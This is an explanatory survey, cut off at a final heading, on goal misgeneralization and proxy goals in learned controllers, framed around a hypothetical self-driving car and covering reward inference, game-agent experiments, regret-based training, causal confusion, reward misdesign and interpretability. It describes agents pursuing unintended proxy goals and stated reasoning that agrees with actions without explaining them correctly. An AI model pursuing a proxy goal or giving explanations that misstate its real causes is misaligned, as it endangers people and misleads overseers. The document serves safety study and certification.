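Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can choose environments with any transition probabilities can recover the reward, up to its scale and an added constant, from a small number of experiments. These differences don't affect the agent's choices, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same behavior in every environment. But the observer can never rule out a reward of 0 in every state, and the result assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that an observer can also recover the reward up to a constant from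 behavior in sufficiently different environments if the agent's choices include a known form of randomness.

Nobody can set the transition probabilities of a real city at will. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses which environments from a fixed set to request demonstrations in, since each demonstration may need a skilled human operator. A certifier can get demonstrations more easily, because the controller provides them and can drive in a simulator as often as the certifier likes.

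### Which ambiguities matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which changes to a reward leave behavior the same. One harmless change, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole drive the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect, so the best actions stay the same in every environment.

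Other changes to the reward affect behavior once conditions differ from those in the test. Suppose hard braking on a dry road stops the car in time 90% of the time and lets it slide into the crossing 10% of the time. One reward gives 0 for stopping in time and −10 for sliding. Another gives −1 for either outcome. Both average −1, so they fit the same driving. On ice, where the car slides half the time, the averages are −5 and −1, so the first reward gives the controller a strong reason to slow down earlier and the second gives it none.

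Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, behavior in one can leave the action's average reward in the other entirely undetermined. The proof requires that the reward can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. Behavior also gives no information about rewards in situations that the controller can never reach during the tests. These results assume more favorable conditions than real tests provide: unlimited data, a finite and fully observable environment, and a controller that is optimal or makes errors of a known form.

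### A wrong goal or poor driving

Real behavior rarely fits that last assumption. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that most algorithms use one of three simple models, all of which essentially assume the agent is optimal apart from some noise.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people act rationally. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner that turns rewards into behavior, including any biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's entire policy π still has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because the planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments need not help, since the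 same construction can fit the behavior in all of them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest, and that reversing both the planner and the reward hardly changes a pair's complexity. A car that always stops for pedestrians could be trying to yield and succeeding, or trying to hit them and always choosing the wrong action. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation cannot supply.

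When a self-driving car drives past a pedestrian at a crossing, a faulty detector explains the failure as well as a proxy goal does. Engineers have an advantage over people who study human behavior because they can test some of the car's abilities separately. If the detector reported the pedestrian in every failed encounter, a missed detection probably doesn't explain the failures. But an end-to-end network may not provide such a report.

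### What the formal definitions leave open

Langosco and colleagues make the necessary assumptions explicit. Their definition, outlined earlier, compares two explanations of a trajectory τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), summed over goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d), summed over policies d

The weights η express how plausible each goal or policy was before anyone saw the drive. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. We can also use these quantities to rank the possible goals, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R). But if the intended goal and a proxy make the observed drives equally likely, only the initial weights determine which ranks higher.

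Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on constructed paths through a small grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.0674 for one that got stuck. A policy that always reached the correct goal also scored 0.9999. The formula therefore separates purposeful behavior from aimless behavior, but only the definition's low-reward condition separates the wrong goal from the correct one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments, which would include city streets.

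Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by a system's behavior, without referring to its weights. Behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system has the capabilities for the intended goal in the test setting, but its behavior there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. To check for this, engineers could give the crossing car a little extra training on quiet streets. If it quickly learned to yield, it probably already had the necessary skills, which would point to goal misgeneralization.

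In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward, and that Shah and colleagues give no reference value for poor performance. This matters in practice because whether a score counts as poor depends on the reference value. If each failure to yield scores −1, the crossing car averages −0.2 on the quiet streets, which is poor compared with a perfect 0 but good compared with the −1 of a car that never yields.

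Marklund and colleagues propose comparing a system's performance with a baseline, the value attained if nobody deploys it. If human drivers fail to yield in 30% of encounters on those streets (an invented figure), the baseline is −0.3 and the crossing car is an improvement. Their second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, is for measuring degrees of catastrophe and would not help much at a crossing. The choice of encounters also matters, since the average is −1 if we count only those with a pedestrian and no stopped car. A regulator using either definition would have to specify both the reference value and the set of situations.

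### The chance of meeting a distinguishing situation

Let p now be the share of test encounters in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions. As with failure-free miles, the chance that n independent tests include no such encounter is (1 − p)ⁿ. On the avenues, p is 0.001, so the chance is 37% for 1,000 tests and 5% for 3,000. If p is zero, the chance is 100% for any n.

Independence is a generous assumption. A thousand encounters at ten crossings where traffic always stops provide much less variety than the number suggests.

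Testers can also meet a distinguishing situation without recognizing it. In 10,000 avenue encounters, the crossing car fails about ten times. Suppose another car has the intended goal but also a random fault that makes it fail in 0.1% of all encounters, whatever the scene. Each avenue encounter has a 0.001 chance of failure for either car, so the number of failures follows exactly the same distribution. An engineer who sees the crossing car fail ten times can reasonably call the failures noise, and a million more encounters would not correct the mistake if the engineer only counted failures.

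Repeating the failed encounters would help tell the two cars apart. The car with the random fault would have a 99% chance of passing all ten repeats, while the crossing car would fail all ten. But the repeats have to reproduce the details that caused the failures. If the test track's standard crossing scene includes a stopped car, the crossing car will pass every repeat, and its failures will look even more like noise.

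Searching the log for a pattern can mislead too. Suppose the log records 20 unrelated features, such as dusk or rain, and each has a 5% chance of seeming linked to the failures by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the log also records whether another car has stopped, the true pattern is clear, because all ten failures lack a stopped car and every successful encounter either has one or involves no pedestrian. If the log doesn't record this, the engineer may well attribute the failures to an unrelated feature such as dusk.

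### Changing one cue at a time

A paired test runs the same scene twice, changing only one cue. If the controller's action differs between the runs, the cue caused the difference in that scene. When the controller or the simulated traffic behaves randomly, testers need to repeat both versions and compare how often each action occurs.

Suppose that in one failure in the log, a pedestrian wore a dark coat and there was no stopped car. The table shows what three possible controllers would do in that scene and in three variations of it.

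| Scene | Yields to every pedestrian | Stops where other cars have stopped | Yields, but misses dark coats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat, no stopped car | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Light coat, no stopped car | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| Dark coat, stopped car | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Light coat, stopped car | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Either faulty controller could have produced the original failure. Changing only the coat would distinguish them, and so would adding only a stopped car. A test with a stopped car and no pedestrian would be less useful, because a careful driver would also slow down in case someone was hidden behind the car.

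Langosco and colleagues used a similar method to separate two proxies. Their coin-collecting agent might have learned to move right or to move to the wall at the end of the level, and both goals produce the same path in ordinary levels. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "move right" but not "move to the wall."

A paired result identifies a cue but does not identify the controller's complete goal. If a stopped car makes the crossing car stop, the controller might be responding to brake lights, to a large stationary object or to the gap that a stopped car leaves in traffic. Removing the stopped car may also change how much of the pedestrian the camera can see. Testing each possibility requires another pair.

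Testers who change one cue at a time can miss a proxy. For example, a controller might stop if another car has stopped or if warning lights are flashing. In a scene with both, removing either one doesn't change what the controller does, so both cues look irrelevant. The controller fails to stop only when the tester removes both.

The more basic weakness is that someone has to think of a cue before it can be tested. Testing 20 cues from one starting scene takes only 21 scenes, which is easy to do in simulation. But a stopped car may not be among the 20, just as an engineer may leave it off a list of features for test scenes.

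### Whether a certifier needs to know the goal

A certifier could object that a car's goal is irrelevant because a pedestrian only needs the car to stop. If the car behaves acceptably throughout its operational design domain (ODD), knowing its goal adds nothing, and if it doesn't, the certifier can refuse approval without knowing why. The certifier could cite Skalse and colleagues' point that ambiguity about a reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. The certifier could also cite Armstrong and Mindermann, since a certificate that named the car's goal would depend on assumptions that nobody could verify by watching it drive.

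Nobody tests every situation in an ODD, so each approval includes a prediction about untested situations. A hypothesis about the learned goal is one way to make that prediction. If a random missed detection caused the single failure in 1,000 avenue encounters, the failure rate on the quiet streets should also be about 0.1%. If the car has learned the proxy goal of following other cars, the rate there should be 20%. Ten encounters on the quiet streets would be a good test, because at least one failure is likely if the car learned the proxy and very unlikely if the fault is random. A failure there could still have another cause, such as poor street lighting, so paired tests would have to follow.

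The objection is right when the tests are a fair sample of deployment. A random sample of encounters on the quiet streets would expose the crossing car's failures, and the certifier could reject it without discussing goals. When an approval extends test results to a new city, a wider ODD or a retrained network, the reply is right, because testers then have to decide which untested situations to stage and can use a suspected proxy to choose where to start.

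Suspecting a proxy justifies running a test much more than confidence in the intended goal justifies skipping one. If a certifier suspects that the car follows other cars, they can find out in minutes by placing a dummy pedestrian at an empty crossing. If the manufacturer claims that the car has learned to yield to pedestrians but offers only the avenue drives as evidence, those drives support the proxy just as well.

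## Experiments in which controllers learned a proxy

In small video games, researchers can tell which goal an agent learned by moving the rewarded object away from the cue that accompanied it in training. These experiments show that training with a correct reward can produce a proxy goal. Experiments on driving systems are harder to interpret because most show a controller relying on a misleading cue, which is not quite the same as pursuing a wrong goal.

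### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, and trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level but usually left the coin behind. The agent had learned a proxy goal, since the reward was correct and the agent kept its skills.

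The coin had a slight influence on the agent. The researchers calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would run into it by accident, and their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would. The failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and a larger share reduced it further.

In the second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the trained agent still went to that corner when the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner did not always work. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore learn a proxy even when the proxy sometimes fails during training.

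In another maze, an agent was rewarded for collecting a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward fitted "collect lines" and "collect yellow things" equally well, so the agent misgeneralized only if the designers wanted it to collect lines.

The last task had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had learned to treat a means to the reward as the goal. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen, which looks like a proxy goal combined with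 an error of perception.

Langosco and colleagues also found two different proxies within a single CoinRun agent. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, peaking just before the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. But in the test with the permeable wall, the actor kept moving right. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that it was to reach the wall, and would have predicted the wrong behavior.

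Shah and colleagues' expert-following agent lost its competence under one shift and pursued a proxy goal under another, so which failure a tester finds can depend on the shift they choose. A tester who only degrades the image may find the loss of competence but miss the proxy goal.

### Training that looks for the telling levels

Adding a few randomly placed coins works if the developer already suspects that the agent ignores coins. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested training methods that find the useful levels without requiring the developer to specify the proxy.

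They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be perfect for the proxy but do badly on the intended goal in that level. If the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with reachable cheese outside the corner is distinguishing. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because the same path achieves both goals.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. Real training stops within some ε of the best average return, so if α ≤ ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. For the crossing car, α is 0.001, so pursuing the proxy lowers the average score by at most 0.1%. Training that comes within 1% of the best score could easily produce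 a car that does this.

The alternative uses regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of what was possible:

regret = best achievable return in the level − the policy's return in the level.

Under an objective called minimax expected regret, an adversary chooses the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and training then tries to reduce that regret. If stopping correctly scores 1 and failing to stop scores 0, the crossing car's average regret on the avenues is 0.001. An adversary that chooses only levels with a pedestrian and no stopped cars raises the average to 1, which gives training a strong signal to change the policy.

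Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of the same levels. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the policy's regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero if the policy can observe everything relevant about the level, because it can then act optimally in each one. The guarantee is weaker if relevant facts are hidden, such as a child behind a bus.

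No practical adversary can search every level, so the researchers compared ordinary training with two approximations. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the regret on each and trains on the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, so it can fill its store with near-copies of a rare distinguishing level.

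Both methods require the best achievable return on a level. One estimate is the highest return that training has produced on that level. The researchers also tried calculating it exactly, which is feasible for a small maze but not for a city.

The experiments tested the methods in three grid mazes, where α could be set directly. In the first, the cheese usually lay in the corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

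| Task | Ordinary training | Training based on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing | Every version learned the intended goal at 1%, and some did at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Learned the intended goal from about 1% | Learned it at shares too low for ordinary training |
| Keys and chests | Pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing | Worked well with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training |

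ACCEL with exact regret did very well in all three mazes, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The researchers also checked that the agents that failed were pursuing the wrong goal. These agents did badly on distinguishing levels but well on ordinary ones, and they scored highly when the researchers counted visits to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese.

Extending ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match most of the regret-based methods at 200 million.

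### Where the regret method failed

The keys-and-chests result depended heavily on the regret estimate. The levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal contain few chests, so an agent seldom earns a high return in them by chance. If no agent has ever done well on a level, the estimate of the best possible return stays low and the level appears to involve little regret. ACCEL then spends its training on less useful levels. Its ability to copy levels seems to have worsened the problem, because it copied the less useful levels too.

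The adversary also needs distinguishing levels to start from. When α was zero, the main versions had none to find. In a separate experiment, ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL then prevented the failure even at α = 0. Similarly, simulated searches for the crossing car's fault must be able to remove the stopped car.

Choosing the levels on which the agent scores worst does not work either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's store, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned little and did badly even on ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because nobody could have done better in an impossible maze, so its regret is zero. A certifier searching for failures could use the same idea to exclude crashes that no driver could have avoided,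 but would need to estimate what a good driver could have achieved in each scene.

When the researchers kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions, some agents found it at nearly every position but failed at a few. A handful of successful tests with moved cheese would not have ruled out such failures.

### What a maze can tell us about a car

These experiments show that a correct reward and an excellent training score do not guarantee that a controller has learned the intended goal. They do not measure how likely a car is to learn a proxy. The failure was prevented when the goal and the proxy differed in about 2% of training levels for the coin, 1% for the dish and 10% for the corner, so it would be rash to apply any of these figures to pedestrian crossings.

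The proxy's prominence explains some of the difference. In the main experiments with the dish, the researchers encoded its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once, to make the dish the easier cue. When they encoded both once, even ordinary training was fairly robust. A stopped car fills more of a camera image than a pedestrian does, which is a reason to worry about the crossing, though image size and repeated inputs are only loosely comparable.

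Real traffic also has thousands of imperfect cues instead of a single one that researchers arranged in advance. That could help, since a varied training set contains counterexamples to many proxies. But the agents trained with cheese near the corner show that a few counterexamples may not be enough to stop an agent from learning a proxy.

The regret method also requires developers to train the controller in situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and the reward must be correct in those situations. Both conditions are easier to meet in a maze than in a driving simulator, where pedestrians must behave realistically when a car doesn't stop and the reward needs a rule for every situation in which the car should yield.

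The maze agents learned from reward, while most driving policies learn mainly by imitation. A policy trained by imitation can learn an unwanted behavior without having anything that resembles a goal.

### Braking because the car is braking

In the standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, a network trained to imitate a human driver learns to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. They call this causal misidentification, and later work mostly calls it causal confusion. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains it with a hidden common cause. A hazard makes the human driver brake, and it also causes the light to be on in the next frames, while the human is still braking. The light therefore predicts braking very well in the recordings. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network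 may not brake until the light comes on.

The brake light is a spurious cue, and calling it a proxy goal would be a stretch. The cloned driver does nothing to turn the light on, and the light triggers only one action. The coin agent, by contrast, reached the end of levels it had never seen through many different actions. The hypothetical crossing car is a borderline case. Its behavior fits the goal of stopping where others have stopped, which is enough for Shah and colleagues' behavioral definition, but a skeptic could reasonably describe it as a bad trigger for the brakes. The difference hardly matters to a pedestrian, but it affects which other failures an engineer should expect, because a car with a goal might also find new ways to reach it.

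De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by giving networks one extra input, the expert's previous action. The tasks included driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot and playing three Atari games, where a small number on the screen showed the previous action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not seen. In the hill, robot and Pong tasks, the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but lowered the game score.

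Their remedy treats each possible set of causes as a hypothesis, so n input features give 2ⁿ hypotheses. They train one network to work with any of these sets by hiding a random selection of features at each training step. They then either let versions of the network act and compare the rewards, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagree most. Either kind of evidence can distinguish hypotheses that fit the recordings equally well.

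The method assumes that somebody can divide the input into meaningful features. Each set of features is a separate hypothesis, so 20 features give more than a million. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features. De Haan and colleagues reduce it by training a single network and fitting a simple model to the results, so they do not have to test every set separately. This works less well if the importance of one feature depends heavily on another.

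### The car that does not restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in more realistic driving. Their networks received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right", and learned from an expert program in the CARLA simulator. Some of the trained cars stopped too often and then struggled to start again, which the researchers called the inertia problem.

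An example with invented numbers shows how a network can learn to stay stopped. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames per second. The expert stays still in 299 frames and accelerates in the last one. A network that ignores the traffic light and stays still whenever the car's speed is zero matches the expert in 99.7% of these frames, but once the car stops, it never moves again. The car's own speed is a spurious cue, like the brake light. The failure is not a general loss of driving skill, because the car can still steer and accelerate.

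To counter this, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed. This encourages the network to extract visual cues about motion, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, and rely less on the speed reading. The added task makes better information available but does not guarantee that the network uses the traffic light for the right reason.

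The researchers tested their drivers on a new benchmark, NoCrash, which has 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, from empty streets to dense traffic. The drivers trained in one town under four kinds of weather, and the tests added a second town and two new kinds of weather. A drive failed if the car had a collision above a set force or ran out of time. Running a red light did not end the drive, but the researchers recorded violations separately.

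None of the compared methods handled dense traffic reliably. This failure is better described as a lack of competence than as reliance on a spurious cue, because the result doesn't identify a cue. Training on more recordings brought diminishing returns and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar conditions. Most driving is uneventful, so a larger data set may add thousands of ordinary minutes for each unusual reaction.

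Performance also varied considerably with the network's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. An authority that tests one network can therefore infer less than it might expect about another network trained on the same recordings. The variation in NoCrash scores does not show whether the networks relied on different cues or just differed in driving skill.

### Good plans without a camera

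A car's motion can also produce good scores in open-loop tests, where the car never carries out the controller's plan. The controller plans a path from a recorded moment, and the tester compares it with the path the human driver took.

Li, Yu and colleagues examined this kind of test in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), using nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives in which the car drives straight ahead in about three-quarters of the scenes. A simple network that received the car's own motion and a navigation command, but no camera images, planned about as well as much more elaborate camera-based systems. A car traveling straight at 10 meters per second will usually do nearly the same for the next three seconds, so its current motion is usually enough to predict its path very well.

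This shows that the benchmark rewards a shortcut, but not that any particular camera-based planner takes it, since two systems can score equally well for different reasons. To find out whether a planner does, testers have to change the scene while keeping the motion the same. Yang and colleagues did this by erasing pedestrians, so their experiment is stronger evidence that planners neglected a relevant cue, although it too was an open-loop test.

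### What closed-loop tests add

In a closed-loop test the controller drives the car, so its errors affect what it sees next. Such tests penalize the speed shortcut, because a car that always continues as before will soon hit something, but they can miss other shortcuts.

The paired routes of Gerstenecker and colleagues come closest to what a certifier would need, because the single change between paired routes very likely causes the lower success rates. But one changed object can cause failure in more than one way. A car that stops for a pedestrian but hits an animal may have learned to respond only to human shapes, or its detector may never have learned to recognize animals.

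The wall across the road, where even the stronger drivers failed, poses a similar problem. They may have relied on the appearance of the road surface, a spurious cue, or they may have had no training with walls across a road and so lacked the skill to react to any such obstacle. Comparing a painted wall with a plain one in the same place would help to separate these explanations. Neither outcome would be good evidence of a proxy goal, because a car with a proxy goal would keep competently pursuing some other identifiable result.

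Sahu and colleagues used unmatched hazard scenes, which support a weaker conclusion because the lower score on them could reflect a loss of competence, a misleading cue or harder scenes.

Some newer controllers, called vision-language-action models, offer a further kind of evidence because they combine camera images with a language model and can write out reasons before they produce a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that received extra reward in training when its stated reasoning agreed with its planned path, and reports a 37% improvement in that agreement. This training should reduce outright contradictions, such as a plan to continue at full speed after the model has written that it will stop.

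Agreement between a controller's text and its actions is a much weaker property than a correct explanation. If the crossing car had a language model and wrote "stopping for the pedestrian" whenever it stopped on an avenue, its text and braking would agree perfectly, even if the stopped car beside the pedestrian had caused both. A tester would have to remove the stopped car and check whether the text and braking changed. If the crossing car then drove on, writing the same sentence would be an obvious contradiction, but writing "road clear" would still agree with its action while the pedestrian remained in danger.

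### When the reward itself is wrong

A controller can also behave badly because it learned exactly what its designers rewarded. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks for flaws in reward functions. They examined ten of the publications closely, usually with help from the original researchers. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

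| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane | Clearly present in 13 of 19 publications |
| Order of preference | A worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | More crashes than people would accept | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
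| Loopholes | Bad behavior that increases the reward | No catastrophic cases; one racing car always stayed near the track's center |
| Missing attributes | An important outcome that the reward ignores | No count |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome that the reward counts twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers who adjust the reward until the agent drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
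| Incomplete description | A publication that leaves out part of the task definition | 9 of 10 publications |

The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying parked scores 0, a successful 10-kilometer trip scores 100, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −150. This reward passes the second check, because crashing scores less than staying parked. But three successful trips make up for two crashes. The car covers 30 kilometers on the successful trips and 10 on the others, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes less than once every 20 kilometers.

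The later version of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards. The first version gave 4,666 times. The teenagers' crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The rewards were used in research projects from 2021 or earlier, so the review is not evidence about the rewards in cars on sale today.

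Mild crash penalties have a practical purpose. If the penalty is severe while the car still drives badly, the best policy may be not to move, and a car that learns this gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They are more critical of tuning the reward by trial and error, since a reward that produces good driving with one training method on one set of roads may have different effects elsewhere.

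A reward learned from people can have the same problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes experiments on three robot tasks in which a system learned a reward by asking people which of two behaviors they preferred. The learned rewards relied on spurious cues even after many comparisons. A controller that maximized such a reward would have a flawed objective from the start, so its bad behavior would not count as goal misgeneralization, although the cause is much the same as in the brake light example.

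The eight checks are attractive for certification because a reviewer can apply most of them before the car has driven. They would catch a reward that ignored pedestrians or made hitting one worthwhile. But the crossing car's reward could pass every check, since it correctly penalizes each failure to yield. The car's fault comes from the avenues where it trained, on which stopping for other cars earned almost the same reward as stopping for people.

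## Inspecting the network for the goal it pursues

Two networks that behave alike on the avenues but differently on quiet streets must have different weights. An assessor who examines the weights might therefore be able to tell the networks apart without testing them on a quiet street. Interpretability researchers try to do this by studying a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a particular input.

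### Three methods on a toy network

The toy braking network from the discussion of proofs is small enough to show how the main methods work. Its inputs are p, for a pedestrian at the crossing, and c, for a stopped car. Its braking output is the sum of two neurons, y₁ = max(0, p + c − 1) and y₂ = max(0, c − p).

| Scene | p | c | y₁ | y₂ | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and stopped car | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
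| Stopped car only | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Probing tests whether the activations contain information about a concept. The researcher records activations in many scenes, labels the scenes and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. Suppose the recordings come from avenues and include only the first three scenes. The rule "there is a pedestrian if y₁ is above 0.45" is then right every time, so the activations contain information about pedestrians. But when another car has stopped, the network brakes equally hard with or without a pedestrian, so its braking doesn't depend on that information.

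Attribution divides an output among the inputs or neurons that contributed to it. One common technique, integrated gradients, raises the inputs from zero to their actual values in small steps and assigns each input its share of the change in output. In the first scene, removing the pedestrian leaves braking at 0.9, while removing the stopped car reduces it to 0. Yet integrated gradients attributes 0.47 of the braking to the pedestrian and 0.43 to the stopped car, so an assessor might conclude that the pedestrian is the main reason for braking. This happens because the technique raises both inputs together, so y₂ never becomes active.

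An intervention changes an activation while the network runs and leaves everything else alone, so any difference in the controller's action is an effect of that change. Claims about causes need an intervention because a probe finds only a correlation, and attribution depends on the starting point and path that the researcher chose.

Even an intervention can mislead an assessor about what a neuron represents. Setting y₁ to 0 in the first scene releases the brakes, which proves that y₁ causes the braking there. The probe had labeled y₁ "pedestrian", but the last scene shows that this neuron responds to a pedestrian only when there is also a stopped car. An assessor with only avenue recordings would have correctly identified y₁ as a cause of the braking but mislabeled it.

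### What the coin agent's network contained

Early work on game-playing agents relied mostly on attribution. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used maps of influential image regions to examine whether agents were making decisions for the right reasons. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also checked its attributions by editing the network.

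*Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent playing CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place at the end of each level. It applies integrated gradients to a middle layer of the agent's network, groups the results into a few features, and identifies each feature from the images that activate it most strongly. Some features detected coins, some buzzsaws and others enemies moving left. The attribution also explained some odd errors. In one case, the agent's estimate of its chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

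Hilton and colleagues tested two of the features by altering the weights so that the next layer no longer received those features. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what made it fail.

| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
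| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had large effects on the intended hazards, so the features influenced the agent's actions. But the agent without the buzzsaw feature still did much better than the original agent did with invisible buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Similarly, if the crossing car still braked after an assessor removed its "stopped car" feature, its network could have a second way to detect stopped cars.

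The coin result suggests that attribution can mislead about an agent's goal. The coin feature contributed positively to the agent's estimate of success, as expected if the agent was pursuing coins. But when Langosco and colleagues later ran the same published network with the coin moved, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into the coin. They used a slightly different version of the game, so more than the coin's position had changed. Even so, the positive attribution in ordinary levels had not predicted this behavior.

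Attribution also depends on who interprets it. Two researchers independently judged whether the features of the same networks made sense. For a network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. For a network trained on 100,000 levels, the ratings were 91.25% and 70%. Hilton and colleagues call the process subjective and noisy. They suspect that features become interpretable only when training is diverse enough, but consider this hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, networks with narrow training, which are the most likely to have learned a proxy, will also be the hardest to inspect.

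### Moving the cheese inside the network

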